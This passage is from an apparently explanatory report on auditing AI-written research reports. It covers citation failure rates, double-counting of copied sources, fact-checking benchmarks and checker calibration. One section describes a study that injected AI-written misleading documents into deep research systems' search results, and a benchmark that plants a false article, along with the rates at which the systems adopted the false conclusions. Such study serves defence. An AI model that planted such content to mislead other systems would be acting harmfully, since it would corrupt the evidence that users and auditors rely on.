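| Study | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Links that fail, ten systems | 5–18% |
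| SourceCheckup | Valid links, models without search | 40–70% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claims that their assigned source supports, 11 proprietary models | 39–77% |
| DeepTRACE | Citations that point to a supporting source, five deep research products | 50–79% |

The studies also differ in how they treat unreadable pages. Onweller and colleagues count a paywalled page as a failed link. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues leave out the roughly 15% of sources that they couldn't read, so a statement supported only by a paywalled page would appear unsupported. Rao and colleagues don't count a page as broken if it blocks automated visitors, because nearly all such pages turned out to be live.

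None of these studies covers the models of late 2026, but *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes some in its comparison of 360 reports from nine deep research systems. On evidence, GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude Opus 5 scored 70 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These scores suggest that the newest systems still differ a great deal, although the automated grader agreed with a human reviewer on which of two reports had better evidence in only 47 of 80 cases. The scores are grades for the quality of sources and support, partly based on comparisons with the other reports, so an auditor can't use them to estimate what share of citations will be wrong.

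### Three sources, or one source three times

A source can exist, load and match the claim exactly, yet add very little evidence. It may be a poor source. In tests by Rao and colleagues, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations were to the discussion site Reddit, compared with under 1% for the other models. It may be out of date, as METR's 2025 post is for the current doubling time. Or it may repeat another source that the audit has already counted. Repetition is the easiest problem to miss, because every copy passes a support check and a row with three sources looks stronger than a row with one.

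Bayes' rule shows how much copying matters. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Take a rumour that an AI company has delayed its next model, and suppose the rumour starts with even odds. A reporter with her own contacts would report the delay with probability 80% if it were real and 20% if it were not, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If three reporters with separate contacts all report the delay, the odds become

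1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

or a probability of about 98.5%.

Now suppose that three websites have all repeated one press release, and that the press release is about as reliable as one of the reporters. The press release has a likelihood ratio of 4. The websites would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The odds are

1 × 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1

or 80%. An audit that treats the websites as independent puts the risk of error at 1.5% when it is really 20%, about 13 times higher.

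Usually an auditor can't tell for certain who copied whom. Suppose the first page is original and each of the other two has a 50% chance of being a copy. If one of them is a copy, it repeats the claim regardless, and if not, it behaves like another independent reporter. Each of the two then has a likelihood ratio of

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

and the final odds are 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 to 1, or 90%. Even a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of the value of the extra pages.

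Independence can also be partial. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's trend checks the statistics, because someone outside METR did the modelling, but it uses the same tasks and so can't check whether they are representative. Much of the evidence in AI forecasting has this limitation, because many papers and posts draw on the same few datasets. An audit that lists five of them beside a claim should record which measurements they share, so that readers don't count one measurement five times.

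### Misleading and AI-written pages

Search results can also contain pages that are wrong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how deep research systems handle such pages. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had an AI model write documents supporting it, varying the documents' style and the apparent standing of the institution behind them. They added the documents to the systems' search results without publishing anything on the web, then counted how many final reports endorsed the false conclusion.

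Two open-source systems, each run on three different models, adopted the false conclusion in an average of 54.7% of reports when one document was added and in none when no document was added. Adding more documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three. The documents' position in the search results hardly mattered, but their style mattered more. The rate was 61.0% when they looked like academic papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. It was highest, at 85.5%, when the documents arrived just before the system wrote its report, presumably because no later research could contradict them.

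Gemini Deep Research, the one commercial product in the test, adopted conclusions from sources of low standing less often, only 8% of the time. But repetition affected it more. It adopted an invented conclusion 27% of the time when one document supported it and 54% of the time when three did, although all three had been written to support that conclusion. By the reasoning above, the second and third documents should have added almost no weight.

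These rates show what happens once a deep research system finds a misleading document. The experiment guaranteed that one would be available, so the rates don't show how often these systems are wrong in normal use. A checker could also have found the information needed to reject the false conclusions, because Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five AI models with web search had all identified as misleading.

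One of the defences they tried closely resembles an evidence audit. After one of the open-source systems finished its report, a second agent checked it claim by claim and corrected it. This reduced adoption of the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. But the checker searched the same contaminated collection as the original system, so it could find the misleading document again and accept it as confirmation. An audit that runs the same searches as the report's author has the same weakness, so its agreement with the report is not independent evidence.

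*DRNOISE* (2026) adds a harder problem, in which the sources imply the correct answer but none states it outright. One task is to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered three shipments on time. The answer can be worked out by combining a vendor directory, certificate records and delivery logs, and a second set of records leads to the same answer. The researchers then add one short trade article that names the wrong supplier, leaving all the true records in place.

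Adding the false article cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%. GPT-5.4 did better in a different agent framework but still lost 48 percentage points. The models were able to do the work, since they had solved most of the tasks without the article. They tended to search less once they had a ready-made answer, and sometimes kept that answer even after retrieving records that refuted it.

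A simple model in the paper shows how a capable agent can fail this often. Suppose that refuting the article takes m further steps, and that before each step the agent has a probability s of deciding that it has seen enough. If it accepts the article whenever it stops early, the probability that it gives the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of five steps has a 67% chance of not finishing, even if it makes no mistakes in the steps it completes. Allowing it more searches wouldn't help, because it stops before it uses them.

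The same problem is common in research on AI strategy. A news article may report that a company has doubled its computing capacity, while the underlying evidence is spread across filings, power permits and chip shipments that have to be added up. These records are better evidence than the article, but no single one contains the claim. A checker that looks for a matching sentence will therefore tend to select the article, which matches the claim almost word for word.

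AI-written pages make these problems worse. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, AI wrote the documents that misled the systems, and giving them a paper-like format took no effort. AI-written errors also appear in published papers. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that hallucinated references in papers from a major series of language-technology conferences increased more than tenfold between 2024 and 2025. A checker that searches for one of those references may find it in the bibliography of a genuine paper and conclude that the work exists.

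Even an accurate AI-written page is usually weak corroboration. It may well summarize pages that the audit has already found, and since the wording will be new, a search for copied text won't reveal the connection. If an audit cites a page that gives no sources and reports no first-hand work, it is safest to assume that the page adds nothing to the evidence already in the row. It may still be useful for finding the original.

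### Judging the citation separately from the claim

A checker that finds a bad citation will often search for a better one, and if it succeeds, a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" can mislead. Suppose a report cites a METR page that doesn't contain the seven-month figure, and the checker then finds the figure in another METR post. Marking the claim "supported" would hide the citation error, while marking it "unsupported" would wrongly suggest that the figure is in doubt.

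*CompareDR* avoids this by asking for two judgments. The checker first compares the claim only with the sources the report cited for it. It marks the citation as supported, partial, contradicted or lacking enough material, or notes that there was no citation. It then judges whether the claim is true, using any evidence. Further searching can't change the first judgment, because the checker is told, "Do not let supplementary sources repair the original-citation judgment." It also must not treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction.

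The two judgments call for different responses:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false or outdated |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited source supports it** | Leave it alone | Correct the claim and look for a newer or better source |
| **The cited source doesn't support it** | Replace the citation | Remove the claim and recheck whatever depends on it |

For a forecaster, whether a claim is true matters more than whether its citation supports it, because a forecast built on true inputs with careless citations may still be sound. But if a third of a report's citations don't support its claims, the writer or system probably didn't read the sources closely, and the claims that nobody has checked deserve less trust.

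The separate check can catch a working link to a study that doesn't support the claim, as one case from CompareDR shows. A Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described a two-stage process in a device called a spinning cone column, with temperatures for each stage and complete recovery of the aroma. The study it cited was about a different technology, GoLo, which runs continuously and has no moving parts. Because the study was on the right topic, only a comparison of the details would have found the mistake. In another case, a task allowed only research from before May 2024, and a report relied on a study that it dated "2024". The checker found that the journal had published the study in September 2024, after the cutoff.

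However, this separation doesn't make the checker reliable. Adding the verification results left the benchmark's agreement with human preferences unchanged at 69 of 80 pairs of reports, though this is a weak test of citation checking because readers can prefer a report for many other reasons. More worryingly, a wider review of the checks found mismatched publication years and cases where a report lost marks because the checker couldn't open a source, even though the instructions had tried to prevent such penalties.

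## Deciding whether a claim is supported

A checker has to collect evidence and then decide which label it justifies. The first step probably causes more of the errors, though people tend to worry about the second. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 real-world claims under three conditions. It judged 51 correctly from memory, 55 with evidence chosen by human annotators, and only 24 with passages from a simple keyword search. The model and the prompt were the same each time, so the poor evidence led it to judge 27 fewer claims correctly than it did with no evidence.

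Part of that drop may come from the scoring. When the retrieved passages don't settle a claim, an audit should answer "not enough evidence", but the benchmark marks that answer wrong if the human annotators had found enough. The score from memory may also be inflated, because the claims are several years old and Claude may have seen professional fact-checkers' articles about them in training. It would not have seen such articles for a claim about last month's AI models.

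### Snippets, documents and repeated searches

The cheapest method, used by SAFE and VeriScore, is to search the web for the claim and compare it with snippets, the few lines of text shown for each result. This works for a date or a job title, which usually fits on one line, but works badly for a claim such as "the doubling time has shortened since 2024", because checking it requires two figures from different parts of a paper and perhaps a caveat from the methods section. When no snippet matches, these checkers often default to "unsupported".

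Huang and colleagues' checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents instead. It reads the sentence in the context of its report and writes up to five search queries, and a language model summarises the documents they find. Because summaries lose details, the checker then writes specific questions about each document and looks for the answers in the text. If the evidence is still insufficient, it repeats the cycle once before giving a verdict and a written rationale.

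A third approach lets the model decide how long to search. In FIRE, a 2025 system, the model writes search queries until it is confident enough to give a verdict. This saves effort on easy claims, but it depends on the model continuing to search when it has too little evidence. Usmanova and colleagues tried a similar loop with Claude Opus 4.8 on their 63 claims. Claude ran a second search on 16 of them, and the number of correct answers rose from 24 to 30. At least 17 of the 33 wrong answers were given without a second search. On 55 climate claims from social media, the loop made no clear difference (31 correct, against 33 with a single search).

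The verdict also depends on how an audit defines "supported". Huang and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if the sources cover every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. They count it as contradicted if a reliable source refutes part of it and nothing equally strong supports that part, and as inconclusive otherwise. This test is much stricter than the one Onweller and colleagues used for citations, which a claim could pass if the source was merely consistent with it. A reader comparing two audits should check which test each one applied before concluding that one text is more accurate.

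### From FEVER to AVeriTeC

Most benchmarks for fact-checking descend from FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) explains that people wrote the claims by paraphrasing facts from Wikipedia and altering some of them. A checker has to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and return the sentences that justify the label. This was hard at first, and the best system in the original paper, *FEVER* (2018), reached 31.87% accuracy. But the task is narrow. According to *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart, 87% of FEVER's claims need only one Wikipedia page. A high score shows that a checker can find the right passage in an encyclopaedia and notice an alteration, but not that it can handle sources that are biased, outdated or in conflict.

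*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) used 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators recorded the evidence for each claim as questions and answers based on web pages. The paper also added a fourth label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The annotators' agreement on verdicts was 0.619, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the labels are open to dispute.

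Raw accuracy on AVeriTeC is misleading because fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. In the development set, 61% of claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be 61% accurate. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o without evidence at 53.2%, below that baseline, and a GPT-4o system with evidence at 72.4%.

AVeriTeC's annual competition uses a stricter score, which counts a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that the 2024 winner scored 63%. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues report in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025) that the 2025 winner scored 33.17%. The drop doesn't show that fact-checking got worse, because the 2025 competition used new claims and a different method for scoring evidence, and allowed only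 open models that could run on a single graphics processor in about a minute per claim.

In the 2025 results, no team scored above 10% on claims with conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. These made up only 6% of the test set, so a team could ignore them with little effect on its overall score, but they may well be the majority in writing about AI strategy. The teams also averaged 16% on numerical claims, compared with 30% on claims about events. Human evaluators read a sample of the evidence that the systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. The published percentages imply that they found the evidence insufficient for 37 claims, 26 of which the systems had declared supported or refuted.

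The competition was also easier than a real audit in one important way. The organisers supplied about 1,000 web pages for each claim, always including the ones that the annotators had used, and had written some of the search queries with the answers in front of them. Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this helps on 20 claims:

| Search method | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim itself as the query | 6 of 20 |
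| Questions written by AI | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 |
| The organisers' full set of queries | 19 of 20 |

An auditing system doesn't know the answer when it writes its queries, so it starts from the first two rows. Better models probably write better questions now, but the competition can't measure that, because every team received the same pages.

Results on one benchmark also transfer poorly to others. When Usmanova and colleagues tested SANCTUARY, which came third in the 2025 competition, it had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on biomedical claims but 0.31 on climate claims from social media. A program that classified those climate claims only by which words they contained, without any evidence, scored 0.59. None of the four datasets in that comparison covers AI forecasting, so a high rank on any of them is weak evidence that a system would audit a forecasting paper well.

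### Reasoning, or being handed the answer?

One widely reported result seems to suggest that good evidence solves most of the problem. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models did badly from memory but much better when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. A Stanford article on the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports that the best setup's macro-F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

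| Model | Without PolitiFact summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| o1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The 0.27 and 0.90 are o3-mini's scores. GPT-4o Search scored highest with summaries, but it gained much less from them because it could already search the web.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and for 98% of claims, one of the six summaries was about the claim the model had to judge. A model could therefore do the task by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. A program that did this perfectly would have been right about 98% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 86% of the time. Copying still took some ability, since the smallest Llama model was right only 41% of the time. Because the models could copy the verdicts, the experiment can't show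 that they reasoned well from evidence. DeVerna and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the key limitation is access to information, not reasoning.

Other results give a rough idea of how much good evidence helps when it doesn't include a verdict. Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with human-chosen evidence for two older Llama models, and the models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across four datasets. By comparison, GPT-4o's accuracy on the PolitiFact claims rose by 59 points, from 27% to 86%. The datasets and models differ, so subtracting one gain from the other wouldn't give a precise estimate, but looking up the verdict probably accounts for most of the PolitiFact gain. Even the 14 to 22 points may overstate the benefit of evidence without a verdict, because the annotators for at least one of the datasets had a finished fact-check in front of them when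 they gathered the evidence.

GPT-4o Search also looked up some existing fact-checks. Without the supplied summaries, 46% of its answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article about the claim. An earlier study, *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), removed PolitiFact pages from the search results, which is a fairer test of whether a model can check something new. DeVerna and colleagues describe its results on the six-point scale as low and inconsistent, with accuracy from 0 to 86% depending on the label. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would surely do better.

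Researchers auditing a strategy paper are nearly always in the harder situation, because nobody has published a verdict on most of its claims. But some claims, such as METR's doubling time, recur constantly in AI forecasting. A team could keep its own dated file of checked figures for these claims and give it to the auditing system. The study supports doing this, because models are good at copying a verdict that someone has already worked out.

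### Checkers on research reports

DeepFact is the closest published test to an audit of a long report. Its test set has 621 sentences from 15 AI-written reports in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. PhD-level specialists labelled the sentences with help from AI checkers. The set includes 143 claims with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence, for example by dropping a qualifier or reversing cause and effect.

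Of the 501 sentences without a planted error, 27% were unsupported. This figure doesn't estimate how often AI-written reports are wrong, because Huang and colleagues chose sentences that were important to the report's argument and oversampled those that another AI checker had doubted. "Unsupported" also includes inconclusive claims, some of which may be true.

The table compares several checkers on this test set. The last row shows results with GPT-5, and the other rows show results with GPT-4.1. The final column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, as shown below.

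| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 23% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | 39% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 20% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 20% |

About 61% of the test claims are supported, so a program that passed every claim would be right about 61% of the time. All four snippet-based checkers (the first four rows) did worse than that because they rejected too many supported claims. SAFE caught as many unsupported claims as the best checker in the table, but it also rejected 59% of the supported ones. Some of these wrong rejections probably happened because the checkers split each sentence into fragments and rejected the whole sentence if any fragment failed.

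GPT-Researcher, a general-purpose research agent, had the opposite problem. It passed almost every supported claim but also 78% of the unsupported ones, apparently because it accepted sources that were only on the same topic. Letting it search more deeply didn't help (68.3% accuracy). A second agent, SmolAgents, had similar accuracy (68.8%), but its published precision and recall are inconsistent with the same mix of supported and unsupported claims, so the table omits it. Pasting a report into a general research agent and asking for a table of verdicts will probably give results closer to GPT-Researcher's than to DeepFact-Eval's, at least with models of that generation.

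Checking related claims in batches of up to ten also reduced the accuracy of DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, from 83.4% to 76.3%. Commercial tools have a reason to batch claims because it is much cheaper.

### How many flags are false alarms

DeepFact-Eval's 87.2% accuracy with GPT-5 isn't enough to judge how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on the share of claims that are wrong, as in the invented audit in the first section. But readers can combine it with the published precision and recall to work out how often the system flags sound claims and catches bad ones. Precision and recall here refer to passing claims, rather than flagging them as in the invented audit, so 91.9% of supported claims passed (recall) and 87.9% of the claims that passed were supported (precision).

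Let s be the share of test claims that are supported. The checker's two kinds of mistake, as shares of all claims, are

wrongly flagged = (1 − 0.919) × s = 0.081s

wrongly passed = 0.919s × (1/0.879 − 1) = 0.1265s

Together they must equal the 12.8% of verdicts that were wrong, so

0.2075s = 0.128, which gives s = 0.617

The unsupported claims are then 38.3% of the total, and the share of them that slipped through is

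0.1265 × 0.617 / 0.383 = 0.204

or about 20%. The description of the test set implies a slightly lower s, about 59%, which would reduce this to 18%. Either way, the checker catches roughly four in five unsupported claims and flags about 8% of sound ones.

Now apply these two rates to a report with 1,000 claims:

| | 27% of claims unsupported | 5% of claims unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 270 | 50 |
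| Correct flags | 215 | 40 |
| False alarms | 59 | 77 |
| **Share of flags that are false alarms** | **22%** | **66%** |
| Unsupported claims missed | 55 | 10 |
| Share of passed claims that are unsupported | 7.6% | 1.2% |

The break-even point, where half of the flags are false alarms, is an error rate of about 9%.

An audit may be useful even when two thirds of its flags are false alarms. In the 5% case, a person who reviews the 117 flagged claims will find 40 of the 50 bad ones by reading about an eighth of the full list. Deleting or "correcting" all 117 without reading them would be a mistake, since it would damage 77 sound claims to fix 40 bad ones.

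These numbers assume that the two rates carry over from DeepFact's test set to another report, and there are two reasons to expect worse results there. First, about half of the unsupported test claims had planted errors, which may be easier to catch than natural ones. If the checker caught 95% of the planted errors, for example, an 80% average means it caught only about 65% of the natural ones. Second, the labels may favour this checker, because in the final round of labelling the experts saw the verdicts and reasons of DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 and could revise their own labels to match. This made the experts more accurate on the known-answer claims, so the revisions were mostly improvements, but some of the checker's persuasive mistakes may have been copied into the labels.

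A newer model might well beat both rates. But if 5% of claims were bad, even a model that flagged only 2% of sound claims and caught 90% of bad ones would raise false alarms in about 30% of its flags.

### When the label is wrong

Benchmarks also contain errors, and these matter more as checkers improve. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and re-examined cases where it disagreed with the official label. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, labels the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as true. The study behind the label found no convincing link for common variants of the CHEK2 gene. But women in the study with one rare mutation had about twice the odds of breast cancer, though the estimate was imprecise. DeepFact-Eval classified the claim as false, and an expert agreed.

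| Dataset | Claims tested | Disagreements | What the re-examination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | In 12, the dataset's own evidence didn't justify its label. Of the other 17, experts could settle 10 and sided with the checker in 4 |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | 32 probably reflected faulty or ambiguous labels |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 14 weren't factual claims. Experts re-examined 30 of the rest and sided with the checker in 28 |

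The paper re-examines the claims on which the checker and the dataset disagreed, and on that basis raises the checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact and from 82% to 93% on Factcheck-Bench. An increase is believable, but its size is doubtful. Re-examining only disagreements could raise the checker's score but never lower it, because any claim that the checker and the dataset both got wrong still counts as correct. The Factcheck-Bench figures are also inconsistent, since siding with the checker in 32 of the 36 disagreements would give 98%, not 93%. The paper's own authors re-examined the disagreements for that dataset. Independent experts re-examined those for SciFact, and in the cases they could settle, they decided against the checker six times out of ten.

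Usmanova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about label noise. They had two Claude models review 40 apparent errors from their four datasets, and both models attributed 38% of them to the label or an ambiguity. They sensibly advise ignoring differences of less than about five points between systems, which means discounting many claims of progress.

Results from the second half of 2026 are mixed. *SciTrue* (2026), an entry in a competition on scientific claims, combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It reached 96.2% on the development set and attributes most of the remaining errors to the benchmark. However, the benchmark scores claims in pairs, and the system used this pairing as a hint, which it could not do with a real report.

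Progress looks slower on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets where the checker receives a document and decides whether it supports a claim. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reported in *GauntletScore* that their company's checker had the highest average so far, 79.51%, compared with 79.45% for the best rival. If the labels are correct, these systems fail about a fifth of the time even though they are given the right document and don't have to search for it. But many of the labels may be wrong. The top systems all score between 59% and 61% on the portion drawn from ExpertQA, the dataset whose labels did worst in the DeepFact re-examination. DeepFact used a different set of ExpertQA's labels, so its result only suggests that label errors contribute to these low scores.

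### Strict judges, lenient judges and disagreement

Two AI judges can have the same score and make very different mistakes. LLM-AggreFact uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Two of the models inside GauntletScore pass about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones, which averages 78%. Imagine a stricter model with the two rates reversed. It would also score 78%, but on 1,000 claims of which 100 are unsupported, the results would look like this:

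| | Unsupported claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge (actual rates) | 33 | 99 |
| Strict judge (invented) | 11 | 297 |

Someone about to publish a forecast might prefer the strict judge, and someone screening 50 papers would probably choose the lenient one.

Combining judges shifts the balance between passing supported claims and catching unsupported ones more than it raises accuracy. GauntletScore accepts a contradiction only when two models agree on it. Compared with its strictest model alone, it passed 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones, and the overall scores did not differ significantly. However, when the two lenient models were both highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, though this happened for only a fifth of the claims. Both models also had the correct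 document, which checkers that run their own searches may not find.

AI judges have other biases that an average score can hide. The models that Usmanova and colleagues tested tended to overuse whichever label was most common in a dataset. An exception was one Llama model, which labelled over 85% of a set of climate claims as refuted when fewer than 20% were. The choice of sources can also introduce a slant. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models cited highly rated sources but leaned towards outlets popular with Democrats, even with PolitiFact excluded. They couldn't tell whether the models, the search engines or the supply of reliable sources caused this. This is a reason to check which outlets a verdict relies on when auditing a politically contested claim about AI regulation.

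The clearest evidence of disagreement between AI bots comes from the social network X, where users can ask them to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1.67 million such requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other false. If each post has one correct rating, at least one bot was wrong on the 47.4% where they differed, so their average accuracy was at most about 76%.

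On a sample of 100 posts, professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, not much more often than Grok (54.5%) or Perplexity (57.7%) agreed with them. Many of these posts were presumably vague or partly true, so any rating would have been disputed. The version of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the bot on X, and its agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from their agreement with one another. An audit should therefore record the model's version and settings and the date, as well as its name.

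## Attaching a confidence score

The number beside a verdict might describe the verdict, the claim or the evidence. Each reading gives a different meaning to two "contradicted" rows in the Longterm Wiki's table, a footnote at 30% and the mistitled publication at 95%:

| If the number describes | "Contradicted" at 30% means | "Contradicted" at 95% means |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | The source probably doesn't contradict the footnote | The record is almost certainly wrong |
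| The claim | The footnote is probably wrong | The record is almost certainly right |
| The evidence | The source is too weak or vague to settle much | The source is clear |

None of these readings fits both rows well. Among the 24 footnotes in the table's opening view, the confirmed ones score 90–100%, the partly confirmed ones 80–90% and the two contradicted ones 30%, so the score seems to measure how well the source supports the footnote. But the contradicted publication scores as high as most of the confirmed footnotes, which looks more like confidence in the verdict. If the column does mix two scales, an editor who sorts by it to find the most certain errors will put the two contradicted footnotes at the bottom.

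Designers of scoring systems can also conflate different meanings of a score. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a deep research system that scores how consistently and sufficiently the evidence supports a conclusion. The paper distinguishes this score from the probability that the answer is right, but then tests the score as if it were that probability.

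### Calibration and ranking

Most researchers study confidence in the verdict, because they can compare it with an answer key. Suppose a checker gives 100 verdicts at three levels of confidence, and experts then work out which verdicts are right. The numbers are invented:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| 80% | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| 60% | 15 | 6 | 40% |

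The checker is overconfident in every band. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band:

0.60 × |0.95 − 0.85| + 0.25 × |0.80 − 0.72| + 0.15 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.11

The stated confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. This figure depends partly on how the researcher draws the bands, since a wide band can look perfect if scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out.

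The Brier score avoids bands. It is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the confidence in a verdict and y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and the example scores 0.18. A checker can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If its true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank right verdicts above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The example has 75 right verdicts and 25 wrong ones, which make 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict scores higher in 978 pairs and ties in 639, so the AUROC is 0.69.

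Two more invented checkers, also right on 75 of 100 verdicts, show how far these measures can diverge:

| Checker | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Gives every verdict 75% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Gives right verdicts 99% and wrong ones 95% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The second checker is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show a reader which verdicts to doubt. The third is badly overconfident, yet a reader who knew how it assigns scores could find all 25 errors by looking for scores of 95%. A reader with time to check only 20 rows needs good ranking. Estimating how many errors remain, or using the probabilities in a model, requires calibration.

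Both patterns occur in practice. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) compares several ways of scoring short answers and the claims in them. With one standard correction, Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.013 on trivia questions but an AUROC of 0.495. GPT-4 had a calibration error of 0.325 and an AUROC of 0.833 on questions built around common misconceptions.

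Good overall calibration can also hide unreliable flags. In the earlier calculation, which applied DeepFact-Eval's error rates to a report with 1,000 claims, 5% of them unsupported, the checker got 913 verdicts right. If it had attached 91% confidence to every verdict, its calibration error would have been close to zero, even though 99% of its passes and only 34% of its flags were right. Anyone measuring an audit's calibration should therefore measure it separately for passes and flags.

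### How checkers produce a score

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, which works with any model and costs almost nothing. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is just more generated text. Training on human writing teaches a model what confidence sounds like, not how often it is right. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the numbers, but they can still be useful because further training can reward accurate ones.

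#### Repeating the check

Another method is to run the same check several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence score. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, uses three runs per claim and reports how often all three give the same verdict. With only three runs, a model that gives one verdict 70% of the time and the opposite verdict 30% of the time will still give the same verdict in all three with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%.

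Agreement also measures stability rather than accuracy. All of the claims in that study are false or misleading, so a model that called them all correct in every run would be perfectly consistent but always wrong.

Repeating a question over several weeks tests more, because the model and the web pages it finds may change. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which the UK fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. One of the five criteria was consistency, which the charity's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines as giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings. Staff annotated by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

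Many of the answers were accurate, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. An audit run only once, on a day when the chatbot answered wrongly, would have recorded the wrong answer with no sign that it was unstable. If a checker gives opposite verdicts on Sunday and Monday about a fact that hasn't changed, each with 95% confidence, at least one of those scores is badly wrong.

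Full Fact also found errors that repeating a question may never reveal, because a chatbot can make the same mistake every day for ten weeks. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

#### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a checker can look at how much probability went to "true" and how much to "false". Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, combine this with a test of the model's reasoning. Their method, PCC, published in January, has three steps:

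1. Add up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true" and of all tokens that mean "false". The difference between the totals is the certainty, so 70% against 30% gives 0.4.
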